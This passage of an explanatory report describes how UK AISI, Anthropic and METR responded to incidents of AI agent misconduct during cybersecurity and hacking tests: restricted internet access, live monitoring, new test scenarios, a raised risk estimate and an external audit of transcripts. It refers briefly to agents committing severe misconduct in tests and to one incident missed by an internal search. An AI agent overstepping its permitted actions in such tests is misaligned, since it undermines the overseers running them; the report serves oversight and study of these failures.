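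UK AISI made similar changes. It no longer gives agents open internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests, and in August it announced finer network controls, live monitoring and extra checks that a task is solvable. According to its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), UK AISI had done extensive work on security, sandboxing and monitoring by 23 October.

Anthropic's usual checks before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real, but it has since added one. In the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty from the incidents.

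In September, Anthropic also signed an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents, initially for eight weeks. It gave METR access to transcripts and employees, and permitted the employees to share confidential information. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collects security companies' reactions to the broader access that METR's researchers received in October. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs welcomed the step but objected that six people can't audit a frontier developer, and that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of material. Anthropic's own search of 141,006 runs missed an incident that had happened six months earlier, which gives his objection some support.
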